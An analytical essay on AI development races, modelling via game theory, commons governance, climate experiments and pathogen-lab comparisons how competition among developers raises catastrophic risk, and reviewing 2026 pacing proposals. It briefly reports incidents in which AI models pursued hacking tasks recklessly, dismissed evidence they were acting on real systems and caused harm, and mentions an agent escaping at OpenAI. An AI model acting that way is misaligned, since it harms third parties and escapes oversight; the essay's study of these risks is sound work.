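The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four incidents as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. That explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. In the company's simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for it, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, while two newer models did so in about 30%. Given the same opportunity, some models therefore acted harmfully more often than others, which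 counts against the view that only the level of capability matters.

These incidents show that a common-cause failure can reach several frontier developers through a supplier as well as through shared training methods. They can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because the number of known cases depends partly on who searched and how thoroughly. Anthropic, for example, searched because of a disclosure by OpenAI. The testers had told Anthropic's models to hack a target and had left off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its commercial products. Anthropic also found that its models never strayed from the exercise they had been set and never hid what they did, so the incidents fell far short of a catastrophic loss of control.

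If one more developer had used the same testing firm, that probably would not have changed whether an intrusion happened that year, but it could have added victims. When a harm can happen repeatedly, the latest developer is not excused just because others were already exposed to the same cause.

### Pressure on rivals

The calculations so far have held each developer's own risk fixed, but a new competitor may raise the others' risk by making them hurry. Suppose each developer has a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, plus 0.25 percentage points for each rival, and that failures are otherwise independent. With four developers, each has three rivals and a risk of 1.75%, so the total is 1 − 0.9825^4, or 6.8%. A fifth developer raises everyone's risk to 2%, and the total becomes 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

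The entrant adds 2.8 percentage points to the total risk, although its own absolute risk is only 2%. If the other four had stayed at 1.75%, the total would have risen by 1.9 points. The remaining 0.9 points come from its rivals rushing more. Marginal contribution, as the companies define it, leaves out that part because it compares five developers at 2% with four also at 2%, which gives 1.8 points.

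*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual starting point for asking whether rivals respond in this way. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

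When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost balance:

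s = μ/(e × n), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more

More teams make this worse because each of n teams has only a 1/n chance of winning. As n grows, a team's own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while a slightly better chance of winning is worth as much as before. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Only one AI ever gets built, so the increase comes entirely from teams taking less care, not from extra chances of failure.

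The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Weak teams then take risks to compensate, while strong teams have less need to. When μ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, a disaster requires a weak team to win, and adding teams makes that less likely. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at an enmity of 0.5. Each entry gives the risk of disaster with two teams and then with five.

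| Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| 3 | 0% → 0% | 8% → 17% | 16% → 33% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 10% → 22% |

The reversal appears only in the middle column of the bottom row, where the risk was already low. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that fewer teams are safer in most situations. Their model describes a single race that ends with the first success, so it fits the feared scenario of a decisive superintelligence better than a market in which several companies keep releasing dangerous models.

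### What later work changes

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different trade-off. In their model, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, and must divide their resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts the balance towards speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

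In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also increase safety, so limiting resources does not always help. If one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. The effect of a new developer therefore depends partly on how it behaves.

In *Racing to Ruin*, adding a second firm does not necessarily lead to more dangerous capabilities. A monopolist stops advancing when the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger. Two firms go at least that far, but if each sees immediately when the other stops, they go no further than a firm would if it wrongly thought its rival was about to stop. When profits grow exponentially with capability, these two limits are the same, so competition does not raise the level of capability reached. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, however,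 both may race until disaster, and if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, this is the only stable outcome.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about capabilities generally increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a rival's stopping by stopping too. This is more realistic, since real companies adjust to each other over time, but the model also makes stopping permanent, while a real company can resume whenever it likes.

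*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end for both. They race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can hold back until safety catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

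Danger can thus make selfish firms careful, but only if caution still protects them. *Racing to Ruin* also models a variant where the danger remains after every firm has stopped. Firms that already face a severe background risk then have little future to protect, so a higher risk prolongs the race. A newcomer that creates a lasting danger, for example by releasing a hazardous model that nobody can recall, might therefore make its rivals more reckless even if they never feared losing customers to it.

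Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms that build on one provider's AI. Competing on safety leads these firms to invest more in it than they would if they coordinated. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves less money for safety, so adding firms does not consistently raise or lower safety spending.

There is less experimental evidence than theory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a game with at least five rounds. A "safe" choice moved a player forward one step. An "unsafe" choice moved the player forward a step and a half and brought a larger immediate reward, but added to that player's private risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the two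 preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both results come from exploratory work done after the original hypotheses had failed. Every game had two players, so the experiment cannot show what a third or fifth player would do. The volunteers also risked only a private setback, whereas a company would be risking everyone's lives. The experiment does support one step in the argument, that people copy a rival's risk-taking.

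Companies have some of the same incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. Anterola and colleagues add that when one company adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards, others come under pressure to match it. Williams and colleagues think that a single defector could set off a rapid decline. These pressures make it plausible that the quarter-point in the worked example is positive, but its size is still a guess and could well differ between a tenth company far behind the leaders and a second one level with the first.

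### When an entrant makes things safer

A new developer may also reduce the total risk if its example or its research makes the other developers safer. Four independent developers with a 1.25% risk each have a total risk of 4.9%, and so do five with a 1% risk each. A fifth developer that brings a 1% risk of its own therefore leaves the total unchanged if it lowers the risk from each of the other four by a quarter of a percentage point, and reduces the total if it lowers their risks by more.

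The most obvious ways for a developer to reduce total risk are research and openness. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews and published the transcript of its most serious incident for others to study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupts malicious operations and passes intelligence to authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing intelligence particularly helps with substitution, in which an attacker blocked by one supplier turns to another, because a warning can reach the next supplier before the attacker does.

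Some capabilities also help defenders, who can use them to repair software flaws before attackers find them. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it judged the model too good at hacking for general release and offered it to a small group of trusted organisations. Participants in this programme, Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon followed with a specialised version of ChatGPT for people who protect critical infrastructure.

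If a company discounts the harm its model does because a rival's model would have done it anyway, it must also discount the credit it claims for protection that a rival would have supplied. OpenAI's version for defenders appeared about a month after Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic's marginal contribution to defence might be a head start of about a month, unless OpenAI acted because Anthropic had.

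A safer product can also draw users away from a more dangerous one. Suppose the entrant with 20 million users causes half as many serious harms per user as its rivals. Each user it takes from a rival then lowers the expected harm by as much as each newcomer to AI raises it, so the entrant reduces accidents only if more than half of its users came from competitors. A safer product does less to reduce misuse, because the attackers it turns away can keep using the more dangerous one.

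Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some merit in a publicly supported developer that puts safety ahead of speed, because it could offer a safer route to the technology and make private firms more cautious. Their result depends on rivals believing that it will be cautious. An entrant that promises restraint and later races like everyone else would add its own risk and put more pressure on its rivals. Some existing developers claim that their presence makes the industry safer, but they need evidence about their rivals' behaviour as well as their own to support that claim.

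## Comparison with fisheries, emissions and pathogen laboratories

An AI developer would have less reason to hurry if it could count on its rivals to be careful. Fishing crews, countries that emit greenhouse gases and laboratories that study dangerous viruses face a similar problem, and researchers have studied those cases for much longer than the AI case. The lessons that apply to AI depend on what a party gains or loses by holding back. This is easiest to see with only two developers.

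### Two developers with one choice each

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a collective-action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it is better off not cooperating. For an AI company, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can still compete in everything else.

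Suppose developers A and B can each hold back a dangerous model until strong safeguards are ready, or press ahead without them. The table gives the value of each outcome on an arbitrary scale, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A presses ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by pressing ahead whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B presses ahead. The same is true for B, so both press ahead and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

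Now exchange the 3s and the 4s, so that shared restraint is worth more than a lead over a careful rival.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A presses ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. A does best by matching B's choice, so the outcome is stable if both hold back or both press ahead. Which outcome they reach depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A and pressing ahead is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, pressing ahead is better for A whatever the value of p.

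A developer is in a prisoner's dilemma only if it believes that a lead over a careful rival is worth more to it than the extra danger costs it. Suppose the lead would bring $20 billion in profit, and a disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $500 billion. If pressing ahead raises the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, the expected cost to the company is $10 billion, and the lead is worth taking. If it raises the chance by 6 points, the cost is $30 billion, and the company should hold back as long as its rival does. This calculation leaves out the public's losses. If a disaster would also cost the public $10 trillion, and the company gave those losses a tenth of the weight of its own, the cost in the 2-point case would rise by $20 billion to $30 billion, enough to turn its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

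In both games a developer must also believe that restraint is a mistake if its rival presses ahead. This is most plausible for misuse when the models are interchangeable, because attackers can use B's unguarded model and A's safeguards stop no attack. Google DeepMind's statement that certain protections work for society only if all relevant organisations adopt them therefore describes a stag hunt, provided the protections are worth adopting once everyone else has them. The statement describes independent accidents poorly, because A's care removes almost all of the risk A itself creates even if B is careless.

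Askell and colleagues point out that a real race consists of many decisions, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two developers play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and B holds back until A presses ahead, and then never holds back again. By pressing ahead, A gains one point this year and loses two in every later year. Holding back is the better choice for A if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This only works if B notices that A has pressed ahead and there is a next round. If progress is so fast that one company could soon gain an overwhelming lead, the race is closer to a game played once.

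Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as the number of players grows. A developer might need to be at least 50% confident that all its rivals will hold back before it does so itself. If it thinks each rival is 80% likely to hold back, it should hold back when it has one rival but not when it has four, because the chance that all four hold back is 0.8^4, or 41%, if they decide independently.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fishers

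Garrett Hardin, an ecologist, gave the many-player version its best-known form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herders share a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herders. If there are ten herders, the one who adds the animal bears only a tenth of the damage, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought fishing nations were doing the same to the oceans.

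Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The first payoff table shows why this can work. A fine of 2 points for pressing ahead cuts A's payoff from 4 to 2 when B holds back, and from 1 to −1 when B doesn't. Holding back gives A 3 or 0 in the same cases, so it is better in both. In equilibrium, nobody pays the fine.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that such rules need not come from a government. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked out a rota over roughly a decade. They listed the usable fishing sites and spaced them so that one net would not block another. Each September they drew lots for starting sites. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day after that, so all had an equal chance at the best sites. The rota took almost no effort to enforce,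 because anyone who took a good site out of turn met the fisher whose day it was.

Ostrom studied cases like this, some of them centuries old, and identified conditions common to the arrangements that had lasted. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules fit local circumstances, and most people bound by them can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, disputes can be settled cheaply, and outside authorities respect the users' right to organise. Larger systems organise these arrangements in layers.

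Ostrom also described failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, so the evidence is that users often, but not always, govern a commons well. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found the conditions well supported.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The leading developers are few, know one another and expect to deal with one another for years. But they cannot see each other's training runs the way fishers in Alanya could see each other's boats, and they have no agreed penalties. The most important difference is that overfishing mainly hurts the people who fish, so the Alanya fishers who helped write a bad rule suffered from it themselves. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in writing the developers' rules.

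Industries whose accidents hurt outsiders are a closer test of self-government. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. It may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. These are only two programmes, and they differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that self-government needs outside enforcement when the victims are outsiders.

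Companies can also cooperate against the public. A price war is a collective-action problem for the firms in it, and customers benefit when the firms fail to solve it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could protect the public, the leading developers' profits, or both.

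### Emissions and the weakest link

With greenhouse gases, the marginal contributions of all emitters add up to approximately the total warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (2021), in *The Physical Science Basis*, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. A power station that emits 10 million tonnes a year therefore adds roughly 0.0000045°C annually, almost regardless of what other power stations do.

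The AI hazard most like emissions is a small, independent chance of losing control at each developer. An emitter can say that its share is small, but not that the same warming would have occurred without it, whereas each of the five companies with interchangeable models could say that the same harm would have occurred without it. Emissions are difficult to address because there are billions of contributors and each bears almost none of the harm it causes. AI has few contributors, and each one's share of the total may be large.

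In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different way that contributions can combine. On an imaginary island, each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its outer edge. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so whoever builds lowest determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer contrasted this "weakest-link" case with cases where contributions add up, and with "best-shot" cases, where only the greatest single effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile. Free-riding is less of a problem on the island than when contributions add up, because citizens who build too low flood their own land. But no citizen gains by building higher than the lowest of the other sections.

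Misuse of interchangeable AI models follows the weakest-link pattern, except that the company with the weakest safeguards may escape the harm. An experiment suggests that large groups do badly even when the weakest member shares the loss. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had people choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each player's pay rose with the group's lowest choice and fell with the player's own effort. Groups of 14 to 16 dropped to the lowest level within ten rounds, while most pairs that stayed together reached the highest. The number of frontier developers is between these group sizes.

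The table compares AI with the other cases, including the pathogen laboratories.

| | Coastal fishery | Greenhouse gases | Pathogen laboratories | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Tens to thousands | Billions of people, nearly 200 states | Dozens | About three to ten leading developers |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the fishers | Everyone, including later generations | Mostly the public | Mostly the public |
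| How damage arrives | Gradually, sometimes ending in collapse | Nearly in proportion to emissions, with possible tipping points | Suddenly | Suddenly for catastrophes, steadily for everyday accidents |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, over years or decades | Hardly, for centuries | Only if doctors contain the outbreak early | A company can withdraw a hosted model but not copied weights |
| How visible each contribution is | Fairly visible, at sea and in harbour | Fairly visible, from fuel use | Poorly visible, since accidents may go unreported | Releases are visible, but training and near misses mostly are not |
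| Does the weakest party set the outcome? | No | No | No, though one bad laboratory can dominate | Nearly, for misuse with easy switching; no, for accidents |

When damage is slow and visible, people can correct their mistakes, though not always in time. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and formally reopened it only in 2024. A developer that releases a dangerous model's weights may never be able to correct the mistake.

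### Experiments with a danger point

Two experiments about climate change are more relevant to AI than emissions are, because both experiments involve a sudden disaster. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and could not get it back. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing what they had left.

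Of the ten groups that faced a 90% chance of that loss, five reached the target. One of the ten groups that faced a 50% chance reached it, and none of the ten that faced a 10% chance did.

Members of a group that shared the cost equally kept €20 each. If a group gave nothing, its members kept an expected €4 each at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups at 10% therefore made the better financial choice by not meeting the target. At 90%, sharing the cost was worth five times as much as giving nothing, yet half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. This is discouraging for AI because developers who think a catastrophe unlikely may see no reason to pay for safety, and developers who agree that it is likely may still do slightly too little to prevent it.

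Everyone in that experiment knew where the danger point was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know. Each of the ten players in a group could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Players could propose a target and make pledges before they contributed, but the pledges were not binding.

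In some groups the danger point was 150 chips, and everyone knew it. In others it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

Groups nearly always avoided the disaster when they knew the danger point, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When they didn't know the danger point, they still agreed on collective targets but contributed far too little to meet them.

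The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the danger point is known to be 150 and the group is on course to reach exactly that. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €1 but loses more than €15, so the group is in something like a stag hunt. If the danger point could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, who also receives €0.05 for every chip contributed. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to the player who gives up €1 for it, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

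By the same arithmetic, a €1 chip would pay for itself if the range of possible danger points were narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large. A modest reduction in uncertainty may therefore make no difference unless it crosses that line.

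A company knows the capability threshold in its policy because it wrote it, but nobody knows the danger point, meaning how capable a model must be before catastrophe becomes likely. A developer that goes slightly past an agreed limit can expect to raise the risk only slightly, and others bear most of that increase. The experiments suggest that agreeing on a limit is easier than keeping to it, and that the agreement will not hold unless a company that exceeds the limit faces a definite consequence. A regulator could provide that consequence by setting a large penalty for exceeding a known limit, even if the danger point remains uncertain.

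The participants were students playing for small sums, whereas AI executives have lawyers, long memories and much more at stake. The executives can also adjust as they see what happens at each step, which the 2012 players could not do once they had contributed. Still, the calculation behind the collapse applies to any player, including an AI developer, that bears the full burden of restraint and receives a small part of the benefit.

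### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Pathogen laboratories are the closest of the three comparisons. They do valuable work that carries a small chance of sudden, possibly irreversible harm to people outside the laboratory. A few dozen institutions create most of the risk, each can truthfully call its own share small, and the risk recurs every year.

Klotz and Sylvester (2012), in *The Unacceptable Risks of a Man-made Pandemic*, counted 42 laboratories working with live pathogens that might start a pandemic, such as the SARS and 1918 influenza viruses, and assumed that each had a 0.3% chance per year of letting one escape. They estimated that a single laboratory would take about 536 years to reach an 80% chance of at least one escape, while all 42 together would take less than 13 years.

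On these figures, the chance of an escape from at least one laboratory is 11.9% a year. Closing one laboratory would lower it by 0.27 percentage points, nearly all of that laboratory's own 0.3% risk. AI developers with small, independent risks of losing control are in the same position, but there are fewer of them, so each accounts for a larger share of the total risk.

The estimate assumes that all laboratories are equally risky, that the risk stays constant and that accidents are independent. It also counts escapes rather than pandemics. In 2004, for example, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, but the outbreak ended after nine cases and one death. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the chance of a pandemic from work on dangerous influenza strains. It multiplies a 0.2% yearly chance of a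 laboratory infection by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection would spread widely, which gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year.

The main dispute is over the annual chance of an escape from a single laboratory; multiplying that chance across laboratories and years is uncontroversial. Ron Fouchier, who estimated it at one in a million for his own laboratory, objected that critics used accident records from other laboratories and ignored the precautions in his. If all 42 laboratories were as safe as Fouchier believed his to be, the chance of an escape would take about 38,000 years to reach 80%, instead of 13. The disagreement is over whether an institution's own account of its safeguards is better evidence than the record of similar institutions. It is likely to recur with AI developers, whose record is much shorter.

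*Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote for the US government, relied mainly on comparing the risks of different experiments because data on human error in laboratories were too poor for confident absolute estimates. Williams and colleagues give the same reason for using marginal risk with AI. Such comparisons can show which of two experiments is more dangerous, but not whether the total risk from all laboratories is acceptable.

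Governments have had more control over pathogen laboratories than they yet have over AI developers. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. Because the government funded many of the competing laboratories, it could hold them all back at once, and none lost ground to another it funded. AI companies have no common funder with that power. Laboratory accidents also differ from AI misuse, in which an attacker can switch from one developer to another.

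### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make it more worthwhile for a company to cooperate. In terms of the payoff tables, they are:

- High trust: the company is more confident that others will hold back.
- Shared upside: it expects more from an outcome in which all hold back.
- Low exposure: it loses less if it holds back and others don't.
- Low advantage: it gains less by pressing ahead while others hold back.
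- Shared downside: it expects less from an outcome in which all press ahead.

In the stag hunt above, A needed to be more than 50% confident in B. Raising the value of shared restraint from 4 to 5 would lower that threshold to about 33%. So would raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, reducing the value of a lead over a careful rival from 3 to 2, or reducing the value of a race from 1 to 0.5. A policy can therefore help by reducing the harm from misplaced trust, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of a rival's honesty.

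Trust and payoffs also affect each other. Askell and colleagues describe virtuous and vicious circles, in which a company that shows more trust gives others a reason to return it, and one that shows less is likely to get less back. They warn that cooperation is harder between close rivals, because each has more to gain by cheating.

Anthropic applies this kind of reasoning to itself in its current policy. Early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI recounts, with the exceptions described earlier. An appendix to version 3.4 now sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

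If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment therefore applies only while Anthropic is far enough ahead to wait with little risk of being overtaken.

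In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to. A player in a stag hunt should behave this way, but Anthropic's standard of trust is very high. In the numerical example 50% confidence was enough, while Anthropic requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so one careless or secretive company would release it from the commitment.

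In the third situation, a competitor has introduced a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Because the cost is modest by definition, this is the easiest of the three promises to keep, but it could still steadily spread good practice.

The appendix requires nothing in what seems the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic does write that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. "Highly capable" here means, roughly, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. A model that only helps novices make known biological weapons does not trigger the first two commitments, though other parts of the policy cover it.

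If every developer adopted only the second commitment, they could all hold back, or none of them could, without breaking it. Each could wait for evidence about the others. Conditional promises like this help sustain cooperation once it exists, but one developer has to hold back first, and the others have to be able to see that it has.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Several developers took steps in that direction between September and December 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, outside evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company and check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement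 with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve, and a company should show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

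Of the five factors, the proposals have done most for trust. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores despite acknowledging, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in response. Kaplan (2026) called the exchange "responding in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it is a small example of the virtuous circle. Embedded evaluators would do more for trust, because they could see breaches that a company did not want to publish.

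Developers that pause are still highly exposed to competition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

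Both companies held back without a binding agreement, which would be surprising in a pure prisoner's dilemma. But a short pause is limited evidence, and a company may have its own reasons to pause, such as poor security or fear of a lawsuit.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. The voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one the company would accept if its rivals were bound too, which gives a rough idea of how much the lack of an agreement matters. Part of the difference may reflect caution about an untried measure, but it is also what one would expect from a developer that thinks shared restraint is worthwhile but sees a competitive disadvantage in acting alone.

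The proposals do least to reduce the advantage of cheating. According to Constantin, OpenAI's essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The lasting institutions Ostrom studied had monitors and penalties. The groups in the 2012 experiment had targets and pledges but no penalties, and they failed when the danger point was unknown. Pachocki acknowledges that uncertainty in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expecting "further transformative capabilities" within a certain range of scores without knowing what they will be.

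A limit can also shift competition to things it doesn't measure. When regulators shortened the season for Alaskan halibut, crews fished harder, and by the early 1990s the season lasted only two or three days a year. Kaplan notes that perplexity is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

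Comparing companies is also awkward because, as Davidmanheim observes, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, the small pieces that a model predicts one at a time. If two models predicted a passage equally well, but one split it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, the second model's loss per token would be about a quarter lower, so it would seem closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character of the same text would remove this particular problem.

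Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law that would address the penalties. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. This comes close to Hardin's mutual coercion. Amodei also believes that a careful company can change its rivals' incentives without a law. When people turn down other employers because Anthropic has some responsible practice, those employers become more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, restraint then puts a company at less of a disadvantage, even when no other company joins in.

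Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying near the front, Anthropic encourages other companies to race as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei accepts the tension but says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Evidence that rivals copied particular practices would support Amodei's account only if the resulting safety outweighed the extra speed, and nobody has measured whether it did.

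A large number of parties also makes agreement harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to get all frontier developers to agree on a method. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so an agreement among American companies alone would protect the public from weakest-link misuse for only a limited time. It could reduce accidents for longer, because the weakest party alone does not determine the total accident risk.

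In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, doubts that the companies should be the ones to decide. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit that suits the leader may protect its lead. AI developers, unlike the fishers of Alanya, also bear only part of the harm from a bad rule, so rules that every developer accepts could still leave the public with more risk than it would choose.

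## Responsibility for harm that no single developer could have prevented

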